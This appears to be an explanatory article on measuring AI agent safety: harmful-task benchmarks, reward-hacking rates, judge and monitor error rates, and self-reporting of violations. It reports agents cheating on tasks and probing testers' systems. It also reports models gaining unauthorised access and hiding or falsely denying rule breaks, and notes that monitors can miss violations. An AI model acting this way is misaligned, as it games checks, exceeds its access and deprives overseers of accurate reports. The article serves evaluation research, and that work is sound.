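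AgentHarm and SafeArena, two benchmarks from 2025, pair each harmful request with a benign one (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*). SafeArena keeps the difference between the two requests small. On AgentHarm, an early test of agents with tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with one (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). A jailbreak is unlikely to make a model more skilled, so most of the increase probably came from greater willingness to do the tasks.

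Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentHazard* that agents carried out between 20.4% and 82.9% of harmful tasks, depending on the model and the harness. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B carried out 58% in the Claude Code harness, 64% in OpenClaw and 75% in IFlow. A harness could raise the rate by making the agent more willing to do harmful tasks or better able to finish them. Without a separate measure of ability, the rates don't show which happened.

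### Do agents fail safely on harder tasks?

If weak agents can't complete difficult harmful tasks, they should look safer as the tasks get harder. Ma, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (November 2025), using a benchmark called OASIS. It has 375 harmful tasks and 60 benign ones, all in a simulated environment with 53 general-purpose tools. The harmful tasks come in three lengths, based on how many tool calls they need, and three degrees of concealment, based on how well the request hides its purpose.

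The testers gave each agent the tasks in two set-ups. In the realistic one, the agent had to choose the tools itself. In the idealised one, the testers supplied the correct tool for each step, so the agent only had to fill in details such as a search term. The idealised set-up is meant to measure willingness with most of the planning difficulty removed. These are the refusal rates for six of the eight models at the least random sampling setting.

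| Model | Harmful refused, realistic | Harmful refused, idealised | Benign refused, realistic | Benign refused, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 95% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 2% | 2% |

Concealment lowered refusals fairly consistently, but task length had no consistent effect. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox". They argue that agents can appear safer on harder tasks because they fail to plan them, and the failure looks like a refusal.

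The idealised results don't fit that explanation well, because refusals of harmful tasks rose for all eight models when the tools were supplied. If agents had been willing to help but got stuck choosing tools, refusals should have fallen. Ma and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that planning interferes with a model's safety training. Alternatively, a ready-made sequence of tools may make the purpose of a harmful task easier to recognise. In either case, difficulty choosing tools can't account for most of the refusals.

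The study also sorts outcomes into refusals before starting, refusals after starting and safety failures, with no separate group for agents that got stuck. Some agents may avoid doing harm only because they get stuck, but testers would have to count stuck runs separately to measure this effect.

A second OASIS measure, the harm progression score, shows what a refusal rate leaves out when an agent stops partway:

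harm progression = harmful steps carried out ÷ harmful steps in the task

GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused similar shares of the harmful tasks, but average harm progression was 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.24 for Qwen. Qwen nearly always refused at the start or not at all, while about three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started the task. A refusal rate counts a refusal after two harmful steps the same as one at the outset. Harm progression distinguishes them, though an agent may also score low because it couldn't do the next step.

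### Strong agents with low cheating rates

The most capable agents don't always have the worst scores. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures cheating on ordinary tasks, also called reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring to get a good result without doing the intended work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

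OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives other results from the tracker: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models. Some of the strongest models have the lowest rates, so greater ability doesn't necessarily raise a model's cheating rate.

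Greater skill may even lower the score, because a model that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat. Part of Astra's lead might therefore come from skill instead of honesty. In one AISI test, a mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the testers' own systems that it set off a security alert. Testers could check for the effect of skill by giving every model some tasks that none can complete honestly.

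Training probably matters as well. Two Gemini 4 models from November 2026, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. AISI found attempted cheating in every model it analysed on its cybersecurity tests, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with ability. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them. Its rates are lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

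CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows a similar pattern, with higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5's rate is nearly three times what it was on Gray Swan's test, so neither figure can be taken as the model's general tendency to cheat.

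Even the ranking of models may not carry over from one safety test to another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks covering different risks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They got 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement.

Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, according to its launch announcement (Gray Swan, 2026). It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

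An agent that rarely cheats on any one run can still cheat often if it runs many times. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time and has 20 independent chances a day, it would cheat at least once on about 15% of days. If the rate halves and users respond by giving the agent ten times as much work, they should expect five times as many incidents. AISI adds that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage or are harder to detect.

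### Scoring success and violations on the same runs

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent benchmarks and found that many still measure only safety. A better approach is to record whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it committed a violation in each run. The share of runs that succeed without a violation is a useful summary. If violations are equally common in successful and failed runs, the weak agent from the first table succeeds without a violation in about 9 of 100 runs, and the strong agent in about 54.

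This joint rate doesn't penalise an agent for going further in a task, because a stalled run scores zero, the same as a completed run with a violation. But an agent that stalls harmlessly then scores the same as one that pays the wrong person, so testers need to report violations separately, ideally with their severity.

HarnessAudit multiplies the safety score by a weighted average of completion (70%), the validity of individual actions (15%) and stability under disruption (15%). Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.41, despite completing less than most of the others, because its safety score was 0.77. (One passage in the study gives the best result as 0.32, but the results table and the formula both support 0.41.) An agent that avoids violations by doing nothing gets a low score, but so does one that does everything and breaks many rules, so readers still need to see the component scores.

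Evaluations also need matched controls, because refusing or holding back can be the right response. Olieslagers and colleagues use them in a September 2026 study of personal assistants. They work for Wajo, which makes Fo, the assistant that came out best, so the test's design is of more general interest than its ranking.

The assistants act in a simulated world where businesses have websites, inboxes and phone lines, and people reply to messages. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers information. In a typical trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't approved sending it, so the assistant should ask first. In the matched control, the user says yes, and the assistant has to send the message. Another kind of trap tests whether the assistant lets a private detail reach a group thread, and its control asks the assistant to share the same detail with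 someone who needs it. These pairs serve the same purpose as the matched triples in RefusalBench, but they test actions instead of a chat model's answers.

The researchers ran every task three times in each configuration. They checked business records and mailboxes to see what had happened, then read the agent's log to see, for example, whether it had asked before paying. Language models judged only what these checks couldn't settle. The study has 60 tasks with traps, 147 controls and 104 errands that measure completion.

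| System | Trap runs with no violation | Trap-task runs with goal met and no violation | Controls passed | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 59% | 48% | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 56% | 94% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 66% | 94% | 64% |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 50% | 92% | 42% |
| Fo without guardrails | 88% | 81% | 93% | 70% |
| Fo | 94% | 85% | 91% | 71% |

OpenClaw and Claude Opus 5.5 (which had the same tools as Fo but only a one-sentence instruction) look almost equally safe in the first column. OpenClaw's joint rate is 16 points lower because it more often avoided a violation without achieving the goal. Because OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, the researchers don't attribute the whole gap between them to judgment.

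Fo's guardrails, which hold back some messages until the user approves them, had drawbacks on the controls, where the user's answer was always yes. Fo passed slightly fewer controls than the basic models, and the simulated user had to reply to it 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the basic models. A user who wants to be left alone might reasonably prefer a few more mistakes to that many questions, at least for errands where mistakes do little harm.

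Wajo's stake in the result matters most where the researchers used their own judgment. They read every violation the graders flagged and decided which were clear harms. The graders flagged 10 violations in Fo's 172 runs, and the researchers judged that none were clear harms. The simulated user also made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and the researchers excluded the 32 runs in which this changed a grade. They plan to release the tasks and graders, which would let others repeat the comparison.

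Joint scoring also covers only the violations that testers have anticipated. Fo's guardrails didn't cover accepting a meeting on a thread that the user had handed over, and in those cases Fo committed the user to meetings as readily as the version without guardrails did.

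## Judges and detectors whose errors depend on the system

A judge that makes the same mistakes with every system can still rank the systems correctly. But if a judge misses more violations by one system than by another, or wrongly flags more of one system's acceptable responses, the scores partly measure the judge's accuracy on each system.

### How a judge's errors enter the rate

Let *a* be the true violation rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Flagged responses are either real violations that the judge caught, which make up TPR × *a* of the total, or false alarms, which make up FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, then,

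measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every system, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the measured rate rises linearly with the true rate. The judge's errors then shrink the measured gap between two systems but don't reverse it.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge's error rates differ between two systems. Attacks succeed half the time on each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Because half the attacks succeed, the judge's accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and the measured success rate is the average of TPR and FPR. Solving these two equations for each system gives the error rates in the table.

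| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge flags more of System B's responses, whether or not they are harmful. Readers would not be able to tell this if a developer reported only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems.

Now suppose that A and B are successive versions of one model, and that the new version is safer, with a true rate of 0.40. Its measured rate is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is worse than the old version's 0.46. The new version would score better only if its true rate fell below about 0.27. The metric therefore fails the right-direction condition, even though the testers used the same prompts and judge for both versions.

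### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System B. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges.

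The denominator is again Youden's J, but for the judge instead of the model under test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is larger than its FPR. When the two are close, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. If J is 0.6, a 3-point error in the measured rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected one. If J is 0.1, it becomes a 30-point error, and the corrected rate can easily come out below zero or above 100%.

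When violations are rare, their rate is hard to measure even with a good judge. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge flags 90% of violations (TPR) and 5% of acceptable responses (FPR). The measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. If the testers had estimated FPR at 6% instead of 5%, the correction would give a true rate of about −0.2%. An error in FPR shifts the result by (1 − *a*) ÷ J times its size, where *a* is the true rate and J is TPR − FPR. An error in TPR shifts it by only *a* ÷ J times its size, so when violations are rare, it matters most to estimate FPR accurately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing adaptively which cases people label, which shortens the confidence interval for the same correction.

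To estimate TPR and FPR, testers have people label a sample of responses and compare the labels with the judge's decisions. Labels are expensive, so testers may label only one system's responses and use the resulting error rates for all systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on exam questions with known answers in several subjects. The judge decided whether each model's answers were correct, and Fiedler used those decisions to estimate how much more accurate one small model, Gemma 3 12B, was than another, Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge.

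| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's decisions, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores ranked the wrong model first, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

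PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is the human-labelled rate. Here the estimate had the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

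Mathematics was an easier case because the judge's J did not clearly differ between the two models. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the correction with shared error rates still put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates safely. Fiedler also advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low.

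Even within one project, the correction depends on the labelled sample resembling the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's decisions on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The judge did well on the sample, with a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 3%. The paper assumes that those rates hold for all the other pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

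### Why the errors differ

A judge's errors may depend on a model's style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often marked those responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study that found lower attack success rates when models gave longer responses. That could be a real difference in behaviour, but the judge's error rates may also change with length.

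*Know Thy Judge* (2025) isolates the effect of style by having a language model rewrite existing responses. People's judgments of the responses hardly changed. But when the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the share of harmful responses that three safety judges missed rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. If half of a model's responses were harmful, the 24-point increase would lower its measured rate of harmful responses by 12 points, even though the responses were no safer. A fourth judge wrongly flagged 6 points more of the harmless responses. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

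The largest recent check against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which has 6,642 labelled responses from four open models under several kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The study swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On unaltered requests, one judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

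Those accuracy figures probably understate how well the judges do in ordinary use. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set, and the set leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also contains only flagged responses, so nobody knows how many harmful ones the first judge missed. The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that people confirmed, which removes false alarms but can't add missed cases. In one comparison, an attack method that relies on many attempts had the highest raw score but the lowest corrected one.

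Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. The same study found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), safety judges disagreed about which model was safest.

Some rankings are more robust to judge errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares models' safety across countries, randomly flipped the judge's decisions at realistic error rates in 1,000 simulations. The models' order barely changed, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. But random flips affect all models alike, and the researchers say their test doesn't rule out systematic bias.

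### Judges that favour their own answers

When a language model judges answers from several models, some of the answers may be its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. A high rating for its own answers isn't enough to show this, because the answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's ratings of its own and others' work, without an independent measure of quality, can find bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference rating of the same answer:

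self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − reference score for that answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of outside judges as the reference for answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answers themselves. But the outside judges are also models, and may share preferences that the judge under test lacks.

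*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference bias even when judges checked answers against a list of criteria. On two benchmarks, one medical and one about programming, the bias grew with the length of the answer. Longer answers are harder to check, which may leave more room for bias.

These studies mostly concern answer quality, and the effect on safety ratings could be larger or smaller. RefusalBench avoided the most obvious form of the effect by banning judges from the same company as the model being judged, but its judges might still treat other companies' models unequally. In Fiedler's biology test, the second judge was a Gemma model, yet its raw decisions underrated the older Gemma and overrated Qwen.

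### Better monitoring and more recorded violations

Once a product is in use, the developer's monitoring replaces the judge. Suppose a developer releases a safer model and a better monitor in the same month, and neither the old monitor nor the new one raises false alarms.

| Per 10,000 runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 150 |
| Share detected | 40% | 90% |
| Violations recorded | 80 | 135 |
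| Violations missed | 120 | 15 |
| Recorded rate | 0.8% | 1.35% |

Violations fell by a quarter, but the recorded rate rose by more than two thirds. With the new monitor, the true rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.89% before the recorded rate fell below its earlier level. Hospitals have the same problem when they look harder for complications.

When violation rates are this low, false alarms can easily outnumber real violations. If the old monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable runs, it would have added 98 false alarms to the 80 real violations. A developer that reduced those false alarms would appear to have made the model safer.

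SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI ran for five months on tens of millions of its staff's sessions with coding agents. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and others they hadn't, so an incident count based on it would be higher than one based on staff reports for the same months. Both counts would still omit any violations that staff didn't report and the monitor didn't flag. The monitor also raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests.

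The simplest fix is to run the new monitor on the old logs. In the worked case, it would find 180 of the 200 earlier violations, so the developer could compare 1.8% with 1.35% and see the true fall of a quarter. This works only if the old logs contain whatever the new monitor examines and the monitor works equally well on both models. If it caught 90% of the old model's violations but only 60% of the new model's, the measured rates would be 1.8% and 0.9%, which would exaggerate the improvement.

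A new judge model or new wording in the judge's instructions also calls for a rerun. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, even after allowing for how often a judge disagreed with itself on identical instructions. The effect was largest when judges gave a rating from 1 to 5, and it met the study's threshold for practical importance on two of the four tasks.

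In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a repeated search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents. The company then discovered that it had overlooked some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, so the count rose by a third without any new misbehaviour. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

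That result is reassuring, but it depends on the first scan, which set aside about 98% of the transcripts, and on a Claude model's reading of other Claude models' work. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the known incidents, those that read the model's written reasoning missed one incident because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as a simulation. So a model that writes more convincing justifications could have a lower recorded incident rate even if its conduct were the same.

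An audit of unflagged cases can estimate what a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 80 of those as violations. The reviewers then read a random 500 of the 9,900 unflagged runs and find three more violations. That rate suggests about 59 missed violations across all the unflagged runs, for a total of 139 and a detection rate of 58%. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 12 to 173. A developer can narrow it by reading more runs, or by sampling more heavily from the runs that came closest to triggering the monitor and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

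Developers can't rerun a monitor on incidents that become public only when someone chooses to disclose them. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 184 of 487 records (38%) involve actual harm, but only 5 of the 285 records that are research demonstrations or responsible disclosures of a weakness do. If researchers published more demonstrations, the share with actual harm would therefore fall, even if harm to users hadn't changed. The paper says the 38% mainly reflects how cases come to be disclosed and doesn't treat it as the risk of deploying an agent.

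### Models that report their own violations

Some monitoring relies on the model's own reports of what it did. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs and reports 30% of those violations, its self-reported rate is 3%. A better model that breaks the rule in 5% of runs and reports 90% of those violations has a higher self-reported rate, 4.5%.

Real models can differ by at least this much. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, and used software logs to determine whether they had broken it. When the rule was in a company document and the agent was told to keep going until it finished, DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the rule in 14.4% of runs. It disclosed 8 of 13 sampled violations. Gemma 4 26B, one of the models that broke rules most often, disclosed 1 of 20. At those rates, DeepSeek would report violations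 in about 9% of runs, while Gemma would report them in 5% even if it broke the rule every time. These estimates are rough because the sample included only tasks on which the model had kept the rule without the extra pressure to finish.

Lee and colleagues found that models with more violations tended to disclose them less often. *The Agent Knew* (2026) suggests the opposite. Of its four models, Gemma 4 most often broke a rule after reading the decisive fact, in 13% of runs, but only 5% of its reports afterwards were false. Qwen3.8 did so in 2% of runs, and 46% of its reports were false. In the *Unfinished-Bench* sample, by contrast, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of its 10. Since a model's honesty can differ this much between two tests, a correction based on one test may be badly wrong for another.

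Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an admission. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined reports by 467 agents that had cheated on tasks. A keyword search identified 95 admissions, while two model judges agreed that 259 reports disclosed the problem at least partly. The admission rate is 20% or 55%, depending on the detector.

Training can change how often a model admits failure without changing much else. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, which rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether the model admitted failure. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. At those extremes, a model that fails 60% of the time would have a self-reported failure rate of 15% or 54%.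 In another test, differences in numerical rounding during training were enough to move the admission rate from 19% to 85%. Larger models also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, though their ability varied more than the small model's did.

Developers can also train for honesty directly. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. Averaged over tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time.

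The 4.4% is the share of all runs, not of violations, in which the model broke its instructions and hid it. The same figure would mean that the model hid a tenth of its violations if it broke its instructions in 44% of runs, or half of them if it did so in 8.8%. A model could therefore lower this figure by breaking its instructions less often, without becoming more honest about its violations.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after training. Training made a clear admission much more likely when the model had misbehaved, but made little difference when it hadn't. In the judge-error formula, TPR rose and FPR stayed about the same, so recorded violations would rise even if the model's behavior didn't change. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that such honesty can extend beyond what a model was trained to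 admit. After GPT-4.1 was trained to admit factual mistakes, it tended to confess hidden objectives when questioned about them.

OpenAI attributes most of the missing confessions to genuine confusion, such as when the model failed to detect its own mistake. A more capable model that detects more of its errors may therefore report more of them, even if it makes fewer. Barak and colleagues add that a model's confession may be honest about what testers ask and still omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

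Evaluators can avoid penalising candour by finding violations independently, as *Unfinished-Bench* does with its logs, and separately reporting the share that the model admitted. In the made-up comparison, the second model would then score better on both measures, with violations in 5% of runs instead of 10%, and 90% of them admitted instead of 30%.

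## Test prompts that depend on the system

Even with an accurate judge, a comparison can be misleading if the prompts put one system at a disadvantage. Testers often collect prompts that an earlier model handled badly. Users change what they ask when a company changes its model, and attackers adjust their wording to the system they are attacking. In each case, the system affects the prompts *P*ᵢ in the general formula as well as the responses.

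### Tests built from a model's failures

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, including 30 that both fail. A developer who wants a harder test might keep only the prompts that one of the models failed.

| Test | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 prompts A failed | 100% | 30% |
| The 100 prompts B failed | 30% | 100% |

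The models are equally good, but each filtered test makes the model that supplied its prompts look more than three times as bad as the other.

A filtered test can still meet the right-direction condition if its prompts stay the same. If a new version of A does at least as well as the old one on each of the 1,000 prompts, it will also do at least as well on any 100 of them.

Refreshing the test can raise the published failure rate even when the models improve. Suppose three successive models fail 100, 50 and 25 of the 1,000 prompts. The first test consists of model 1's 100 failures, and model 2 fails 20 of them, or 20%. The developer then builds a second test from model 2's 50 failures. If these include all 25 of model 3's failures, model 3 fails 50% of the second test. The failure rate published at each launch has risen from 20% to 50%, even though model 3 passes every prompt that model 2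 passes, plus 25 more. The series of published scores therefore fails the right-direction condition.

The second test contains only prompts that model 2 failed, so rerunning model 2 on it would give a failure rate of 100%. Readers could then see that model 3 is better, but the comparison would miss any new weaknesses in model 3 on prompts that model 2 passed.

If testers have a set of failures from each model, they can compare the models without testing the whole pool again:

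B's failure rate on A's failures ÷ A's failure rate on B's failures = B's total failures ÷ A's total failures

The shared failures are the numerator of both rates on the left, so they cancel. For A and B, the ratio is 30% ÷ 30% = 1, which correctly shows a tie. Model 2 fails 20% of the prompts that model 1 fails, and model 1 fails 40% of the prompts that model 2 fails (20 of 50), so the ratio is 0.5, which is also correct. This works only if both sets of failures come from the same pool and are complete or randomly sampled.

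Testers can also add some of the prompts that A passed. They could keep the 100 prompts A failed, add a random 90 of the other 900, and count each added prompt ten times. B would fail 30 of the first group and, on average, 7 of the second, for an estimated 30 + 7 × 10 = 100 failures in 1,000, the same as A. The test would use 190 prompts instead of 1,000, but B's estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

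Selecting prompts because a model failed them causes two other problems. The first is that models often respond differently to the same prompt on different tries. Suppose a model fails every prompt 10% of the time at random. The prompts it failed once are no harder for it than the others, so on a second run its failure rate on them would drop from 100% to about 10% without any change in the model.

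Keeping only the prompts that a model fails also concentrates the test's labeling mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts have the wrong label, so that a correct response counts as a failure. A model that responds correctly to those 20 and fails 5% of the other 980 has 69 recorded failures. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the full set to 29% in the filtered one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) similarly cautions reviewers that a question may stump models without testing advanced knowledge.

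### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

The benchmarks mentioned earlier, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, are called Production Benchmarks. They are its main measure of whether models produce forbidden content. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI drew them from difficult conversations with real users and introduced them because its models were already scoring near the top of its earlier tests.

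The company says the error rates don't represent average use. It publishes recent results for older models next to those for the new one, and advises against comparing these results with scores in earlier system cards. This prevents most of the confusion caused by refreshing a test, but it doesn't remove the advantage a new model may have on prompts chosen because earlier models failed them.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared results on the benchmarks with what happened after release, across nine categories of forbidden content and three changes of model. In some cases, the two moved in opposite directions.

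| Category | Models | Unsafe replies on the benchmark | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In 13 cases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the benchmarks gave the right direction in seven. Three of the six misses were in the extremism category, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the benchmark couldn't show a change. The other three are the first three rows of the table.

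Readers can't convert a benchmark score into a rate in ordinary use by dividing it by a constant, because the ratio between the two varies by model. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21.0% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its rate in ordinary use. For GPT-5, the benchmark rate was about 750 times the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) nevertheless uses a constant for a test of gender bias. The test has more than 600 prompts that often produced biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model. OpenAI chose them to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests and divides each model's score by 10 to estimate bias in normal use. If the real ratio differs between models as much as it does for harassment, the adjusted scores could rank the models wrongly.

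### Humanity's First Exam

Developers of ability tests also select prompts that models have failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each family written around one seed question. In May and June 2026 the researchers gave candidate seeds to five models, four times each, and kept only those that any model got wrong at least once.

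This filter is much weaker than one that keeps only questions a model always fails. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 19% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries. With five such models and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake in the 20 tries is 64%. So the exam can include many questions that models usually get right. In the published results, the five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family.

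The choice of the five models may have affected the ranking. Two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Google and Anthropic each had eight chances for their models to get a question into the exam, and OpenAI had four. If models from one company tend to share weaknesses, this imbalance could slightly favour OpenAI. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% on the stricter measure. Astra is also newer than all five selection models, and may simply be more reliable. The published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations.

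Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. That period began around the time researchers were choosing questions based on the errors of the models then available, so part of the progress may come from the selection. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to keep the exam up to date. If Google added 34 families to the present 136 and Astra met the stricter standard on half of the new ones, Astra's score would fall from 92.4% to about 84% with no change in the model.

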